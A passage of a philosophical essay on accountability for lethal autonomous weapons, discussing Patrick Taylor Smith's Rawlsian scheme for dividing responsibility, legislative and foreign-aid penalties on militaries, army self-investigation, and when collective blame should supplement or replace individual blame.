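Acknowledgement matters most when each person's share is small. In the contaminated-blood scandal that Storrs-Fox discusses, an apology from one doctor could not have covered all the harm. Similarly, the Procurer could apologize to the farmers' families for the waiver, but not for a planning system with no mention of snow.

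Organizations are worse at dealing with grief and anger. *Find the Gap* discusses a proposal to help groups develop better habits instead of looking for ways to blame them for the past. The paper objects that if machines do most of the work, members of even a well-meaning organization may be unable to respond properly to someone it has harmed. They may be as helpless as an airline agent who can't do anything for the person at the desk. An armed force could send an officer to visit the farmers' families, but the visit would mean little if the officer couldn't explain the attack or promise any change.

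### Smith's division of accountability

Patrick Taylor Smith, a philosopher who has taught ethics to American naval cadets, thinks we should stop asking first who was morally at fault. Smith (2022), in *Resolving Responsibility Gaps for Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, builds on John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked what rules people would choose for society if they didn't know their own place in it. In Smith's view, a person is responsible when a fair institution assigns responsibility to them. He gives three grounds for starting with institutions:

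- Unfair burden. Individuals can't gather and process enough information to prevent wrongful attacks by themselves. In Smith's example, a drone clearing a room uses radar and laser sensors and decides to kill someone faster than its commander can follow.
- Influence on agents. Institutions shape what people can perceive and do. A unit that relies on drones to search buildings will lose some of its ability to manage without them.
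- Collective values. Some things that matter in war, such as proper authority and civilians' security against arbitrary force, depend on institutions and not just on soldiers' good character.

An article from The Cove describes an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to decide on AI target recommendations that the commander "neither built nor reviewed", and who may have to answer for them.

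Smith would then split accountability into kinds. The company that designed a weapon might have to compensate victims, while the commander's career might suffer. Courts could reserve criminal penalties for others, and still others could face public disapproval. To decide who should face which kind, we should imagine that we don't know which position we will hold. If we might turn out to be either a young lieutenant or an executive, we would reject a system that protects generals and executives, as well as one in which the lieutenant answers for nothing.

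This would hold accountable people whom ordinary blame misses. Smith has seen the computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics and that indirectly influence what the military buys. The simulations include no civilians. The consultants contribute too indirectly to any particular death to be blamed individually. Miller (2025) extends joint responsibility to designers and makers who knew a weapon was unpredictable, but this might not cover the consultants either. Smith can still ask why they should be free of all accountability when they had far more time to think than the lieutenant did.

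But it matters who is included when we imagine not knowing our position. Smith mostly discusses people inside the defence system. Suppose a strict rule would reduce the number of farmers killed from four to one, but would end the career of one of the six people involved. Someone who knows they will be one of the six has a one in six chance of losing their career and gains nothing. If they could also be one of the four farmers, the rule gives them a one in ten chance of losing their career but reduces their chance of being killed from four in ten to one in ten, so almost anyone would choose it.

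Smith can reply that his system must comply with the laws of war, so its members can't bargain away civilians' lives. But the members would still have to decide how much testing is enough, and the farmers should count in that decision.

A second difficulty is that Smith's view may explain who is accountable without settling who did wrong. If the rules make the Commander lose a promotion after any mistaken attack, the Commander is accountable, but the families may still ask whether the Commander did wrong. Smith presents his view as a supplement to individual responsibility, and it works better as a supplement than as a replacement. We can use it to decide how to share the burdens of a failure, and an inquiry can still look for fault. We should insist more on fault as the penalty gets heavier, because a lost promotion can be treated as a risk of the job, but prison can't.

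### Who could punish an army?

Smith's scheme also needs someone to run it. Within a state, the legislature is the obvious candidate because it controls the money. Congress used this power in a December 2025 defence bill that withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over videos of strikes on suspected drug boats. The burden fell mostly on the people who could hand over the videos, which makes this much fairer than a fine on the whole force.

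Other states can also penalize a military unit by withholding aid. An American law named after Senator Patrick Leahy bars aid to foreign military units when there is credible information that they have committed gross violations of human rights. Aid can resume if the foreign government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice. The law uses a collective penalty to encourage individual trials. But it covers crimes such as torture and murder, not careless mistakes, and it does not apply to America's own forces. An army supplied by its own country's weapons industry may also not need foreign aid.

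Armies mostly investigate themselves. We say that people hold themselves responsible when, for instance, they confess and make amends without being forced. An army can do something similar, and Brereton's inquiry, which was part of the Australian military's own inspectorate, shows that this can achieve a lot. But an army that judges itself can also decide to stop, and victims can't make it continue.

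In *Al-Skeini v United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had a duty to investigate the deaths of Iraqi civilians during its occupation of Basra, and that inquiries controlled by the soldiers' own chain of command were not independent enough. That seems the right minimum standard. An internal inquiry can count as part of holding an army responsible if an outsider can see the evidence, question the conclusions and order further steps. Otherwise it is closer to self-examination, which may be sincere and useful but leaves the families depending on the army's goodwill.

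### Adding to individual blame or replacing it

Blaming the organization can also end the search for responsible individuals. Filler worries that people will use a machine's output to insulate themselves morally, and saying "the system failed" can serve the same purpose. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the American legal scholar Brandon Garrett found that no individual was charged in about two-thirds of the cases that federal prosecutors settled with companies. This doesn't prove that the settlements protected anyone, since some of those companies may have had no employee whom prosecutors could convict.

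Punishing an organization can add to the punishment of individuals or replace it, and Canada may have done both after its soldiers in Somalia tortured a teenager, Shidane Arone, to death in March 1993. One soldier went to prison for manslaughter and torture. The government added to this punishment in 1995 by disbanding the whole Canadian Airborne Regiment, after videos of racist behaviour and brutal initiation rites had also come out. But in 1997 it cut short a public inquiry before the inquiry had finished examining the part senior officials had played, so the regiment's punishment may have replaced theirs.

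Collective blame adds to individual blame when three conditions hold. Investigators must examine individuals' conduct whatever they conclude about the organization. They must also identify a particular organizational failure, such as the missing list of known faults, because nobody can correct "systemic problems" in general. Finally, someone outside the force must be able to check whether it has corrected that failure.

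Collective blame can fairly replace individual blame when a proper inquiry finds no individual at fault, or when the individuals' faults are too slight to punish. The replacement is unfair when investigators stop at the organization because that is easier. One way to tell is to ask what they would have concluded if they had not been allowed to blame the force. In the farmers' case, they would probably have examined the Procurer's waiver much more closely. If so, they should examine it that closely anyway, and also blame the force for letting one person waive the retest without telling the people who would fly the weapon.
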